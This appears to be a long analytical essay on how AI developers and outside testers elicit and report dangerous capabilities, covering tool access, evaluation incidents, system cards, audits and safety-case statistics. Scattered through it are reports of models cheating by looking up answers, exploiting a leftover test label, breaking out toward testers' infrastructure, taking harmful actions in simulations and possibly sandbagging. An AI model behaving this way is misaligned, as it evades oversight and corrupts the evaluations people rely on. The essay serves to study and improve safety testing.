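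UK AISI had considered the risk acceptable with earlier models and admitted it didn't revisit that judgement quickly enough. Its staff must now justify internet access for each test. The institute is also adding live monitoring, finer network controls on its ranges, and checks that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

### What safer substitutes leave out

Testers can avoid many of these dangers by replacing real targets and tools with safer substitutes. A substitute can strengthen or weaken a claim that the model lacks a capability, depending on whether it makes the task easier or harder. A simulated target that no one is defending is easier to attack than a real one, so a failure against it is stronger evidence that the model lacks the capability. A failure is much weaker evidence if the agent lacks a tool that the threat actor has.

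An isolated network gives the model a command line and targets but no connection to anything else. This is a fair way to test whether a model can exploit a program that the tester supplies. It weakens claims that a model can't carry out a whole attack on a real organisation, because attackers look up their targets, download tools and read about newly discovered flaws. It also weakens claims about automated AI research, for which an agent may need papers, code and data from the web.

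Testers can fill some of these gaps in advance. They can put a fixed collection of software inside the sandbox, which would avoid the outside connection that OpenAI's package server had, though they would have to guess what the agent will need. They can also give the agent the public information an attacker would have found. If the agent still fails, the missing connection is less likely to be the reason.

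Simulated services stand in for the websites, email accounts and company systems that an attacker would encounter. They respond only in ways their builders allowed for, so an unusual attack that would work on the real service may produce an error. This weakens claims that a model can't discover new kinds of attack. The problem is worse if a second language model simulates the service. Anthropic used this method to study misbehaviour, where it mattered what a model would try. A capability test also has to establish whether an exploit worked, which the second model would have to guess.

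People are especially hard to simulate. In 2023, ARC's testers could let GPT-4 get help from a real TaskRabbit worker, but after UK AISI's incident, testers have good reason to use scripted characters instead. A lie that would fool a real person may fail on a scripted character, either because the character is written to be too suspicious or because the script doesn't account for a clever lie. If a model fails to deceive a scripted character, that is weak evidence that it can't carry out attacks that depend on deception.

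A model may also behave differently if it recognises the simulation. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 incident, that model took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always stated beforehand that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic was cautious about applying the result to the real world. In a capability test, a model might similarly recognise the test and sandbag.

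Recorded web pages let an agent read the web without being able to change it. The tester saves a set of pages and serves them from inside the sandbox, leaving out any that contain the test's answers. That would have prevented the cheating CAISI found when GPT-5 looked up solutions online. But the agent can't log in, fill in a form or follow a link to a page the tester didn't save. Recorded pages work well for questions with a known set of sources. Tests that use them give weaker evidence that a model can't find obscure information or use a flaw published last week, and they can't support claims about tasks that involve opening accounts or buying things.

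Simulated laboratories replace bench work with written exercises or software that calculates a result. This least weakens claims that a model can't plan an experiment, since planning happens on paper anyway, but it greatly weakens claims that the model can't guide someone through the work. Real experiments fail because of contaminated samples, faulty equipment and poor technique, and a simulation that leaves these problems out can't test whether a model would help with them. Software also can't give reliable results for methods its builders don't understand, so it is a poor basis for claims about novel weapons.

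The trial with 153 participants avoided this problem by using a real laboratory, but few testers could repeat it for every new model. CSIS recommends that the US Congress fund controlled biological facilities and secure cyber ranges, which would give testers more realistic places to work.

### Do models now get fewer tools?

The new rules restrict access, but it is unclear by how much. The biggest change is probably at UK AISI, where internet access on cyber ranges is no longer the default. Most of Anthropic's hacking tests already ran offline. Anthropic's rules also allow exceptions if it and the outside tester can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted limits. OpenAI had intended to keep ExploitGym offline from the start, so stricter isolation there mainly enforces the original plan.

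Live monitoring could lower scores even if the tools stay the same. Irregular warns that existing monitors flag most of the legitimate attacks in a hacking test, while the incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. A much better monitor that wrongly stopped only 1% of legitimate runs would still stop about 100 of them for each dangerous one. The average score would hardly change, but the stopped runs would probably include many of the longest and most aggressive, which are the most likely to reveal a dangerous ability. Under METR's 2024 procedure, the wrongly stopped runs would be spurious failures.

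Instructions to stay within bounds create a similar problem. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's normal scaffold and system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model). This is a large gain in safety, but it reflects the models' inclinations rather than their capabilities. An attacker with direct access to a model could leave those instructions out.

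OpenAI, Anthropic, UK AISI and Irregular do not explain in their accounts of the incidents how they will correct capability results for lost tools or interrupted runs. UK AISI hopes that finer network controls will preserve realism. Anthropic has called for a wider discussion of how to weigh the realism of internet access against its risks, and Irregular plans a white paper on the subject.

Testers could correct a new model's score for missing internet access by running an older, less dangerous model with and without access, then adding the difference to the new model's score. This adjustment would probably be too small. UK AISI found that newer models gain more than older ones from a larger token budget, and the same may be true of internet access. Testers who can't measure the loss can still report which tools were missing and avoid claiming that the model can't do tasks that depend on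 them.

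## Who checks that the tools were adequate?

Even if testers report which tools were missing, someone still has to judge whether the gap mattered. Most outsiders have only the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model to describe its safety tests. To judge a system card's claim that a model can't do something, a reader needs to know which tools and scaffold the model had, its inference budget, how many attempts it was given and why it failed. A few outside organisations see more, usually because the developer has agreed to show them.

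### The 2025 critique of developers' reports

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all publish test results to support their claims that their models aren't too dangerous to release. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) argued that the models often performed well on the tests and that the companies usually didn't explain why the results indicated safety, especially for biological weapons and hacking. He also thought the companies were under-eliciting their models and sharing too little for outsiders to tell how large the problem was.

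One of his examples was OpenAI's o3. OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, which would cross its High threshold. It reported results from four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. According to Stein-Perlman's companion post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, o3 scored close to the maximum on the first test and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI didn't explain how these scores led to its conclusion, or what score would have changed it. Better tools would not have helped, because the model was already passing the tests.

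His example from Anthropic is more relevant to tools. Anthropic claimed to have shown that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could not do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Stein-Perlman thought Anthropic had substantially under-elicited the model on at least one of the tests, and probably on more. If so, the low scores reflected Anthropic's set-up as much as the model's ability.

The first problem is much easier to fix. A company can explain its reasoning in a few paragraphs, while better elicitation takes engineers and computing power.

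Outside evaluators have left gaps in their reports too. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access to the model. If a report doesn't describe that access, readers can't tell whether an evaluator who found nothing worrying was able to look properly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM, and recommended more transparency where reporting was still limited.

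### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra and biology

Reports have become more detailed since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains why the company judged that Astra had reached its Critical threshold in cybersecurity but not in biology. In OpenAI's threat model for Critical biology, an expert uses the model to develop a new pathogen.

In several of the biology tests, the model has to predict the results of unpublished laboratory experiments, so it can't have memorised the answers. OpenAI ran them on Astra and on a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. Three of the tests appear below.

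| Test | What OpenAI supplied | Indicative threshold | Astra | Helpful-only version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein | Measurements for about half the mutations | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Results of a laboratory screen of virus–host interactions | Tools not listed | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | Python, sequence-analysis software and specialist AI models | 9.40 | 13.13 | 12.58 |

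The tools in the third test are the kind a well-equipped biologist would use. The AI models came from the ESM, Evo and Boltz families, which work with proteins, genomes and molecular structures. For the second test, OpenAI wrote that success would require using existing tools, but did not list the tools Astra had.

OpenAI gives no token budget or number of attempts in its descriptions of these three tests, and it doesn't explain where Astra's predictions went wrong. Readers therefore can't tell whether the scores were still rising when the runs ended. The helpful-only version did slightly better than Astra on two tests and slightly worse on the other, so refusals probably weren't the reason for the low scores.

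OpenAI has also answered part of Stein-Perlman's criticism by publishing its thresholds and how it chose them. It describes them as preliminary and difficult to set, and based them on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra fell well short of all three, so only a large amount of under-elicitation could change the conclusion. Some toolkits tested on hacking tasks have produced much larger gains than Astra would need to reach the thresholds.

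A fourth test shows why reasons for failure matter. The model received five candidate proteins and had to identify which would bind to a target. Only one in each set did, although OpenAI didn't tell the model that. Picking one protein at random would be right 20% of the time. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, while Astra and its helpful-only version both scored 0.0%.

It is hard to believe that a stronger model knows so much less about proteins. Astra may have answered in a way that the scoring didn't reward, for instance by naming several proteins, or it may have been sandbagging. OpenAI read the transcripts and found that some earlier versions of the model had worked out from a label left in the test environment that there was only one right answer. The label would have raised scores, so it doesn't explain the zeros. OpenAI retired the test, partly because of the label, but still reported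 that Astra was below the 30% threshold.

In another test that OpenAI is retiring, Astra designed DNA sequences in competition with Ledidi, a free design program. Astra won 11% of the time, against a threshold of 90%. OpenAI doesn't say whether Astra could run Ledidi. An agent that could start from Ledidi's design and try to improve it, as a biologist could, would probably have won more often. OpenAI is dropping the test because another AI model graded the designs, and that model's predictions might not match laboratory results.

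### What SecureBio added

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, also tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's production classifiers turned off. It found that the helpful-only version could reproduce published biological AI models to an average of 83% of their original performance across six tasks, compared with 69% for GPT-5.6 Sol. UK AISI has tested agents for the same ability, which would give an attacker access to restricted biology tools.

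SecureBio's scores on knowledge tests use a correction for refusals. They count the share of correct answers among the questions the model didn't refuse:

corrected score = correct answers / (all questions − refused questions)

Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and gets 35 of the other 60 right. Its corrected score is 58%. Without refusals, it could have scored anywhere from 35%, with all 40 of those answers wrong, to 75%, with all 40 right. The correction works well if the refused questions are about as hard as the rest, but a model is most likely to refuse the questions that seem most dangerous. Running the helpful-only version would avoid the problem. But according to OpenAI, SecureBio's scores on the knowledge tests came from the ordinary pre-release version.

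OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published in November, reports the results for Astra's successor. One new exploratory test, run by the outside company Sequitur Research, measures how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model can carry out by itself. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) quotes OpenAI's description, in which the model modifies the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation and plans how to check the results. This test comes closer than a prediction test to OpenAI's definition of Critical, part of which covers a model connected to tools and laboratory equipment. However, it still has the weaknesses of simulated equipment.

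In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the new models probably weren't Critical in biology, but he wasn't confident. He worried that they might recognise the tests and underperform on purpose, which readers can't check from the scores.

### Resources in the AI research tests

OpenAI also judged in September that Astra was below its High threshold for AI self-improvement. Here it describes the resources more fully. In PostTrainBench Lite, for example, the agent has to improve a small open-source model, and it gets one H100 graphics processor, internet access, a stored collection of datasets and five hours. In another test, the agent also gets one H100 and tries to make a small language model train faster. Its score is the fraction of the original training time that it saves:

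score = (original time − new time) / original time

A score of 0 means no improvement, and the best human solution scores 72.38%. In a set of 72 machine-learning competition problems, the agent can submit up to three solutions and see each one's score before improving it.

These details let a reader spot limits that would weaken an inability claim. The full version of PostTrainBench allows ten hours, twice as long as the Lite version. Someone trying to automate research would be unlikely to stop an agent after five hours or limit it to a single processor. OpenAI notes that success in such a small training set-up doesn't demonstrate the ability to run frontier-scale training. By the same reasoning, failure under tight limits is weak evidence of what the model could do with a company's full resources.

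The most realistic of these tests uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which had taken experienced staff hours to days to fix. Astra scored 78%, below the indicative threshold for High. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI decided that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High threshold. The newer model is more capable, so the September decision may still have been right, but the short gap suggests how soon a developer may have to replace such a claim and how little time an outsider would have to check it.

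### How OpenAI ruled out a Critical cyber capability in July

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, describes a more thorough attempt to show that a model lacks a capability. The main evidence was an internal test called VulnLMP, in which GPT-5.6 Sol looked for flaws in widely used and well-protected software, including web browsers. The test's scaffold could pursue many lines of investigation in parallel, and some runs lasted several days. The model had the source code and could build its own tools. A separate program checked the model's evidence, because a crash alone doesn't prove that an attacker could exploit the flaw.

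Sol found some credible flaws and gained partial control over how some programs used memory, but it never produced a complete working exploit. OpenAI attributed this mainly to poor judgement. Sol chose badly among the leads it could pursue, and it had trouble turning crashes into something an attacker could use. METR would probably call this a real failure, because it has no obvious quick fix. The biology results don't include this kind of explanation.

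OpenAI described the inference budget only as high, without giving the number of tokens, programs or runs, so another team couldn't try to match the test. It then applied Sol's result to two smaller models, Terra and Luna, because they had done worse than Sol on simpler hacking tests. This is reasonable if the test showed the most Sol could do, but otherwise the conclusions about all three models are weaker.

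The table compares what OpenAI disclosed in its descriptions of these tests.

| | Critical biology, Astra | High self-improvement, Astra | Critical cyber, GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Named for some tests | Named for some tests, such as internet access and a graphics processor | Source code, build systems and checking software |
| Scaffold | Not described | Not described | Outlined |
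| Inference budget | Not given | Hours and hardware for some tests | "High", with runs of several days |
| Attempts | Not given | Three submissions in one test | Not given |
| Reasons for failure | Not given | General comments | Poor judgement about which flaws to pursue |

OpenAI gives more exact figures for tests that weren't decisive. Sol had five attempts at each task in ExploitBench and either two or six hours in ExploitGym. For CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on web applications, OpenAI averaged the score over three attempts and ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because it had trouble setting up the rest.

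### Outside testers can get different scores for the same model

Both of these system cards include hacking results from Irregular, which ran the models in its own scaffold. One of Irregular's tests, FrontierCyber, asks a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in real software and devices. In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or about 10%. In September, it reported 34 of 226, or 15%, for the same model.

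Irregular had evidently changed the set of challenges. It may also have improved its scaffold or raised the budget, but OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. These figures therefore don't show how much more Sol could have done in July with better elicitation. The extra successes have no bearing on the July decision if they came from new and easier challenges, but they would suggest that Irregular had under-elicited Sol the first time if they came from a better scaffold.

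UK AISI also tested Sol, which completed The Last Ones, the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, in 7 of 10 attempts. Sol never completed a second range, Doing Life, although it reached step 21 of 23 in three attempts. The institute judged that Sol could attack at least small company networks with weak security once someone had given it access and told it to do so. It also warned that its ranges were simpler and smaller than real company networks.

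### When OpenAI declined to claim inability

On 7 August, less than a month after ruling out a Critical cyber capability in Sol, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule one out in Astra. OpenAI wrote that it had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days and expert opinion. It was still benchmarking the model and planned to ask government agencies and AI safety organisations to test it as well.

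OpenAI gave no details of the tools or budget in that announcement, but it had little need to. A developer that says "we can't rule this out" doesn't have to show that its test setup was as capable as any an attacker could build. Outsiders also have less reason to doubt a conclusion that delays the company's own product.

The evidence became more specific over the next month. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. But this benchmark uses known flaws, which the model may have seen in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then took over the program using a different flaw it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. According to OpenAI, Astra did much better than Sol on this test and found two previously unknown flaws. In a test led by OpenAI's experts, Astra needed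 12 hours to find and exploit a flaw in a well-protected operating system.

OpenAI now used a version of ExploitGym, the test that had led to the Hugging Face incident, that stays offline and doesn't let the agent install packages. It disclosed both restrictions. They don't weaken the conclusion about Astra, which the other tests support anyway. If OpenAI later uses the same version to argue that a model can't write exploits, readers will know to ask about internet access and package installation.

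### What an auditor would need to see

The best guide to outside access is *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026), which divides it into model access, information about the model, and time.

They describe three depths of access to the model. Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it on the evaluator's own data. White-box access lets the evaluator examine and change the model's internal states and control the fine-tuning more fully. The information given to the evaluator ranges from minimal to comprehensive and covers the training data, how the developer deploys the model, the developer's own test results and the safeguards.

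Charnock and colleagues wrote about evaluations in general, so an auditor who only wanted to know whether the elicitation was good enough would need items from several parts of their scheme.

| Question for the auditor | What would help answer it | Where it falls in the scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Did refusals or filters lower the score? | A helpful-only version, with classifiers off | Black-box access |
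| Did the model misunderstand the task or give up? | Its raw written reasoning | Black-box access |
| Could an attacker improve it with training? | Fine-tuning on the auditor's own data | Grey-box access |
| Which tools will the released model have? | A list of its tools, permissions and scaffolds | Minimal information |
| Which elicitation techniques did the developer use? | A statement from the developer | Minimal information |
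| Was the scaffold any good? | Its design, including how it builds prompts and runs the loop | Comprehensive information |
| Why did the developer's own test runs fail? | Full reports and transcripts | Comprehensive information |
| Could a better scaffold do more? | Time to build and debug one | More than three weeks |

An auditor with minimal information can find out which tools the product has and which techniques the developer says it used, but not whether those tools and techniques worked. For instance, a broken browser would show up only in the transcripts.

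Charnock and colleagues combine model access and information into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They suggest AL3 for cases such as release decisions that depend on test results. This would include any decision to release a model with lighter safeguards because it did not show a dangerous capability in testing.

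An auditor of elicitation might not need everything in AL3. AL2 already includes fine-tuning and mainly lacks the transcripts and the design of the scaffold. Access to the model's internal states would help most if the auditor suspected sandbagging, since it can reveal abilities that don't appear in the outputs. A developer unwilling to grant white-box access could still share its transcripts.

Developers have some good reasons to limit evaluators' access. Fine-tuning access and information about classifiers could help an attacker if they leaked, and evaluators can work out details of a model's design from the probabilities it assigns to each word. Transcripts of a biology test may contain dangerous information. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, letting evaluators read documents on site, and using temporary accounts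 and confidentiality agreements. They point out that other industries already do much of this. Supervising evaluators would still take time from staff preparing a release.

### How much time outsiders get

Time is often the tightest limit. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and another evaluator, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025. In their view, evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't build their own scaffolds or rerun failed tests, and find only the more obvious problems.

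SecureBio had somewhat longer with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), it received access on 26 October, gave OpenAI its first findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. That is 15 working days, compared with the 20 that the EU's Code suggests for most evaluations. SecureBio received the versions OpenAI was considering for launch only on 6 November, which left six working days to test them.

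SecureBio also had good access to the model, though only for a short time. It tested one version with the biological classifiers off and another, which OpenAI hasn't released, with no biological safeguards. It found that an early version with the classifiers off rarely refused requests in a test about evading the screening of DNA orders. In response, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused all of them. But SecureBio was running its own tests, so its work didn't check whether the tools OpenAI used in its tests were adequate.

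### When must a developer involve outsiders?

The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models, in addition to doing their own tests. A signatory is exempt if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if the signatory looked for qualified evaluators early on and couldn't find any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

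The first exemption has the same weakness as the Code's lighter-touch tests. An under-elicited model may look no more dangerous than the old one and so be exempted from the outside test that would have exposed the mistake.

The Code also requires "appropriate" access, information and time for these evaluators. Charnock and colleagues note that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative, and that the Code doesn't specify what any of these involve. They propose that these correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively. If the AI Office accepted that reading, a company that met only the best-practice standard would not have to show its evaluators any transcripts.

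Anthropic's policy requires outside review of its risk reports only in some circumstances. It also provides for a yearly third-party review, but that review covers whether Anthropic followed its procedures, not whether its conclusions were right. The 2025 version of the policy had an elicitation clause in which Anthropic promised basic fine-tuning, so the reviewer could have checked whether Anthropic had done it. Anthropic dropped the clause in 2026, so the reviewer now has no rule on tools to check.

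### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has gone further than a procedural review. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR the full and redacted drafts, along with other material that wasn't public, and METR agreed with the conclusion.

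METR then reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) published separate reviews of the 11 February version and a revised version it received on 3 March, and explained what had changed between them. It had an unredacted copy, so it could judge what Anthropic was leaving out of the public version. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented the evidence clearly, although more analysis would have helped in some places.

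METR was more critical of the next report. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its less capable models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this. The updated version of METR's review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, keeps that conclusion. METR again had non-public material from Anthropic, so its objection was not simply that information was missing from the public report.

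In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about misalignment in high-stakes settings in its next risk report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It found the report far from good enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and it wasn't sure Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared from outside.

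METR's agreement therefore depended largely on the claim that the models were unable to do certain things. If they had been able to do more than the tests showed, METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low would have been weaker. So the quality of the elicitation matters even when the review is about something else.

The reviews show that an invited outsider can publicly disagree with a developer, but also that much depends on the terms of the invitation. In its pilot with four developers, METR stated that the companies had made no redactions important to its conclusions other than those it pointed out. Readers can learn from such a statement whether the redacted evidence would have changed the result, though they can't check this themselves.

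### What a developer's word is worth

An evaluator who can't see a developer's tests can ask the developer to attest to certain facts. Charnock and colleagues cite the example of METR's 2025 work with OpenAI, in which OpenAI attested that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results.

This attestation takes little effort, reveals no secrets, and offers some protection against under-elicitation by the outside evaluator. If METR had given a model a poor scaffold and OpenAI's engineers had got far better results with another, OpenAI couldn't honestly have signed. But both teams may have missed the same improvement, and "doesn't contradict" allows a fairly large difference between their results. A more useful attestation would state the highest score the developer had reached on the same tasks, and the tools and budget it had used.

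### Does anyone audit the tools themselves?

Nobody appears to have the regular job of checking whether a developer's tools were adequate to support an inability claim. METR comes closest, because it can see unredacted evidence and criticise the tests behind a claim. But METR reviews whether the developer's conclusion about risk is justified, and it may agree with that conclusion for other reasons, as it did in October.

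Outside testers such as SecureBio and Irregular measure what the model can do on their own tests, not whether the developer's tools were adequate. They would expose under-elicitation most clearly by running the developer's tests and getting higher scores. Lower scores would show very little, since the developer knows its model better and has usually had longer to work with it.

The EU's AI Office could use its legal powers to check whether the tools were adequate, but because its staff is small, it is likely to use them only when there are serious doubts.

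In 2024, METR proposed the most direct audit, in which a second team tries to beat the first team's score. A developer could do this now by giving the second team the same tasks, a helpful-only version of the model, the transcripts of the failed runs and enough time to build a better scaffold, then publishing both scores with the tools and budgets used. If the second team gained only two points after a month, readers would have much better evidence that the first score was close to the model's limit. If it gained 30 points, the developer would have to withdraw the claim or explain why no attacker could do the same.

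## Can a failed test with tools support a claim of inability?

Even if no second team can beat a developer's score, the developer still has to explain what that score implies about harm in the real world. A safety case sets out this reasoning as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and aircraft. An inability safety case is based on what the system can't do.

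*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how such a case might look for hacking. The researchers came from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, and the UK institute. They chose inability because it is the simplest and best understood reason to believe that a system won't do something. Developers were already relying on it, often without spelling out the steps of the argument.

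### From the top claim to a test score

A developer can start with a broad claim and break it into narrower ones until a test result can support each of them. The developer can split a claim into parts, such as one for each kind of attack, or replace it with a claim about something similar that is easier to test. Each step requires the developer to defend a further claim, either that the parts cover everything that matters or that the substitute is a good stand-in.

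In the hacking example, the steps are roughly these:

1. The system poses no unacceptable cyber risk if its developer deploys it.
2. This is true if neither conventional attacks nor novel ones, unlike any seen before, pose such a risk.
3. Conventional attacks pose no such risk if the system can't help with the easiest dangerous scenarios. In one of these, it helps a technical non-expert find or exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could.
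4. The system can't give that help if it doesn't bring the non-expert up to apprentice level on two sets of capture-the-flag puzzles, one for finding flaws and one for exploiting them.
5. Testers can measure this by watching people use the system, or by running it as an agent, alone or with some human oversight.
6. In each of these set-ups, the score was below apprentice level.

The tests cover only conventional attacks. The developer can't test for attacks that nobody has imagined, so it relies on monitoring after release, a procedure for revising the safety case, and a plan for taking the system offline in an emergency. Even a safety case based on model inability therefore depends partly on the developer's ability to respond to novel attacks.

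Goemans and colleagues use the term "defeater" for a reason why a claim might fail despite the evidence. For example, testers under commercial pressure might pick tasks the system does badly on, and scoring skills separately might miss what they can achieve together. Setting the apprentice level is also difficult, because it requires measuring how real non-experts and apprentices do with only internet search, and volunteers in a study may not try as hard as criminals.

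A case that depends on several claims is less certain than any one of them. The template treats each claim as true or false, but Goemans and colleagues suggest that later versions could assign probabilities. If a case needs eight independent claims and the developer is 95% confident in each, it can be only 66% confident that all eight are true.

### The claim that testers tried hard enough

One of these claims is that the testers did not under-elicit the system. Goemans and colleagues attribute under-elicitation either to sandbagging or to what they call "prosaic" under-elicitation, in which the testers don't do enough to bring out the system's abilities.

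How much effort testers should put into improving the agent depends on the threat actor. Limited effort may be enough if the threat actor is a novice. For a sophisticated attacker, testers should match the state of the art, which typically includes tools such as a web browser, scaffolds, and fine-tuning. Goemans and colleagues largely follow METR's 2024 guidelines on when to stop improving the agent.

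As evidence, the developer can then document its elicitation and give independent reviewers the report and transcripts. This is probably the most useful kind of evidence, though outsiders seldom get to see the transcripts. The developer can also show that it followed published guidelines and passed audits of its quality management, but this evidence is more indirect because a company can have excellent procedures and still use a poor scaffold.

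The testers can also track public leaderboards for agents, such as GAIA and Cybench, along with code-sharing sites and new research papers, to see whether their agent has fallen behind published work. This check can't detect undisclosed improvements, and some groups, such as criminals with an excellent hacking scaffold, have good reasons to keep their best methods secret.

Finally, if a model still fails after fine-tuning on examples of success, that is evidence of inability. But attackers with private data might succeed where the tester failed. A state, for example, might have its own database of unpublished software flaws, and training on better examples can make a model better at hacking. Testers can't measure how much such data would help because they don't have it.

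For both defeaters, Goemans and colleagues propose setting the capability threshold conservatively enough that the system could improve somewhat in the real world without becoming dangerous. The argument then depends on whether this margin is large enough.

They also have to assume that the two causes of under-elicitation are the only important ones, and they acknowledge that they have no evidence for this. The assumption seemed reasonable in 2024, but the restrictions that testers adopted after the 2026 incidents may be a third cause, since they can lower a score even if the testers were diligent and the model did its best. We could broaden the definition of "prosaic" under-elicitation to include these restrictions, but the evidence above would not reveal their effect, because good documentation, a clean audit and a current scaffold would all still suggest a well-run test.

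### What fifty failures can rule out

A numerical example shows how much depends on the margin. Suppose an agent with a command line and standard security software attempts a hacking task in 50 independent runs and fails every time. Let p be its true success rate with those tools. The chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

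p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 5.8%

The tester can therefore say, at the usual confidence level, that the agent succeeds less than 5.8% of the time with these tools.

Now suppose that a threat actor has better tools, which multiply the odds of success by ten. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a success rate of 5.8% corresponds to odds of about 0.062. Ten times that is 0.62, and converting back gives

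0.62 / (1 + 0.62) ≈ 38%.

The 50 failures can't rule out a 38% success rate for the attacker, but 38% is not a prediction. The true rate in the test may have been far below 5.8%, in which case the attacker's rate will be lower too.

A factor of ten is within the range that researchers have measured. The table converts some of their results into changes in odds and applies each one to the same 50 failures.

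| Improvement | Change in success rate | Odds multiplied by about | Upper bound after 50 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1 | 5.8% |
| METR's prompts and tools for GPT-4 | 30% to 38% of tasks | 1.4 | 8% |
| Illustrative case | | 10 | 38% |
| Palisade's improved scaffold for GPT-4o | 43 to 79 of 85 puzzles | 13 | 44% |
| The Incalmo toolkit for Claude Sonnet 4 | 3 to 37 of 40 networks | 150 | 90% |

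These gains came from different models and tasks, so a tester can't look up the right factor for a new test. But the gains show that a guess could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

To keep the bound below 5% after a tenfold increase in the odds of success, the tester would need 571 runs without a success. More runs reduce the uncertainty about the success rate with the tested tools, but they don't measure how much other tools would add.

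The calculation also fails when a task is impossible without a certain tool. The success rate without the tool is zero, and ten times zero is zero, so the only remedy is to provide the tool.

The runs must also be independent, and the task must be solvable. If all 50 runs share a fault, the tester has in effect observed one failure 50 times. UK AISI once misconfigured a hacking test so that nobody could have solved it. The model kept trying to cheat, and it set off a security alert by running code on an outside service to try to reach the institute's testing infrastructure. Fifty failures on that task would have produced the same reassuring 5.8% without showing whether the model could solve a correctly configured version.

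### How large should the safety margin be?

A safety margin is the gap between the performance a tester has measured and the level that would be dangerous. In the example it has to cover the difference between zero observed successes and the 5.8% that chance allows, but that is the easy part. It must also cover:

- tools and scaffolds that exist but that the testers didn't try
- tools and scaffolds that others will build before the next test
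- larger inference budgets and more attempts
- fine-tuning on better data, if the threat actor can get at the weights
- the difference between the test tasks and a real attack.

Some of these gains multiply. If better tools raise the odds tenfold and a year of scaffold progress raises them another threefold, the odds rise 30-fold in total and the bound rises to 65%. If a success rate of 50% would be dangerous, the developer can't claim inability, even though the model never succeeded.

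After 50 failures and no successes, the odds of success could increase by a factor of about 16 before the bound reached 50%. After 500, they could increase by a factor of about 166, just enough to cover another gain as large as Incalmo's. A developer could therefore support a claim of inability with a very wide margin, but 500 long runs with large token budgets would be expensive. The model would also have to fail every run, which is rare for a capable model unless the task is far too hard for it.

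The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy doesn't help here, because it applied to effective compute, and nobody has a reliable way to convert that into a success rate on a particular task. If a developer published its factor with the evidence for each part, critics could at least test it.

### The objection that no test can set an upper bound

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that a failed test is not strong evidence that a model can't do something, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its best performance. More fine-tuning, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model might turn the failure into a success. One of the paper's examples is GPT-4 Turbo's improvement with Project Naptime's tools. Barnett and Thiergart work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute,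 which studies catastrophic risks from AI.

They add that a model can learn during a task from the text it is processing, such as a manual or the results of its own attempts. If a tester breaks an attack into component skills and finds that the model is only partly competent at each, it is hard to predict, even with better tools, whether the model could learn the rest during the task.

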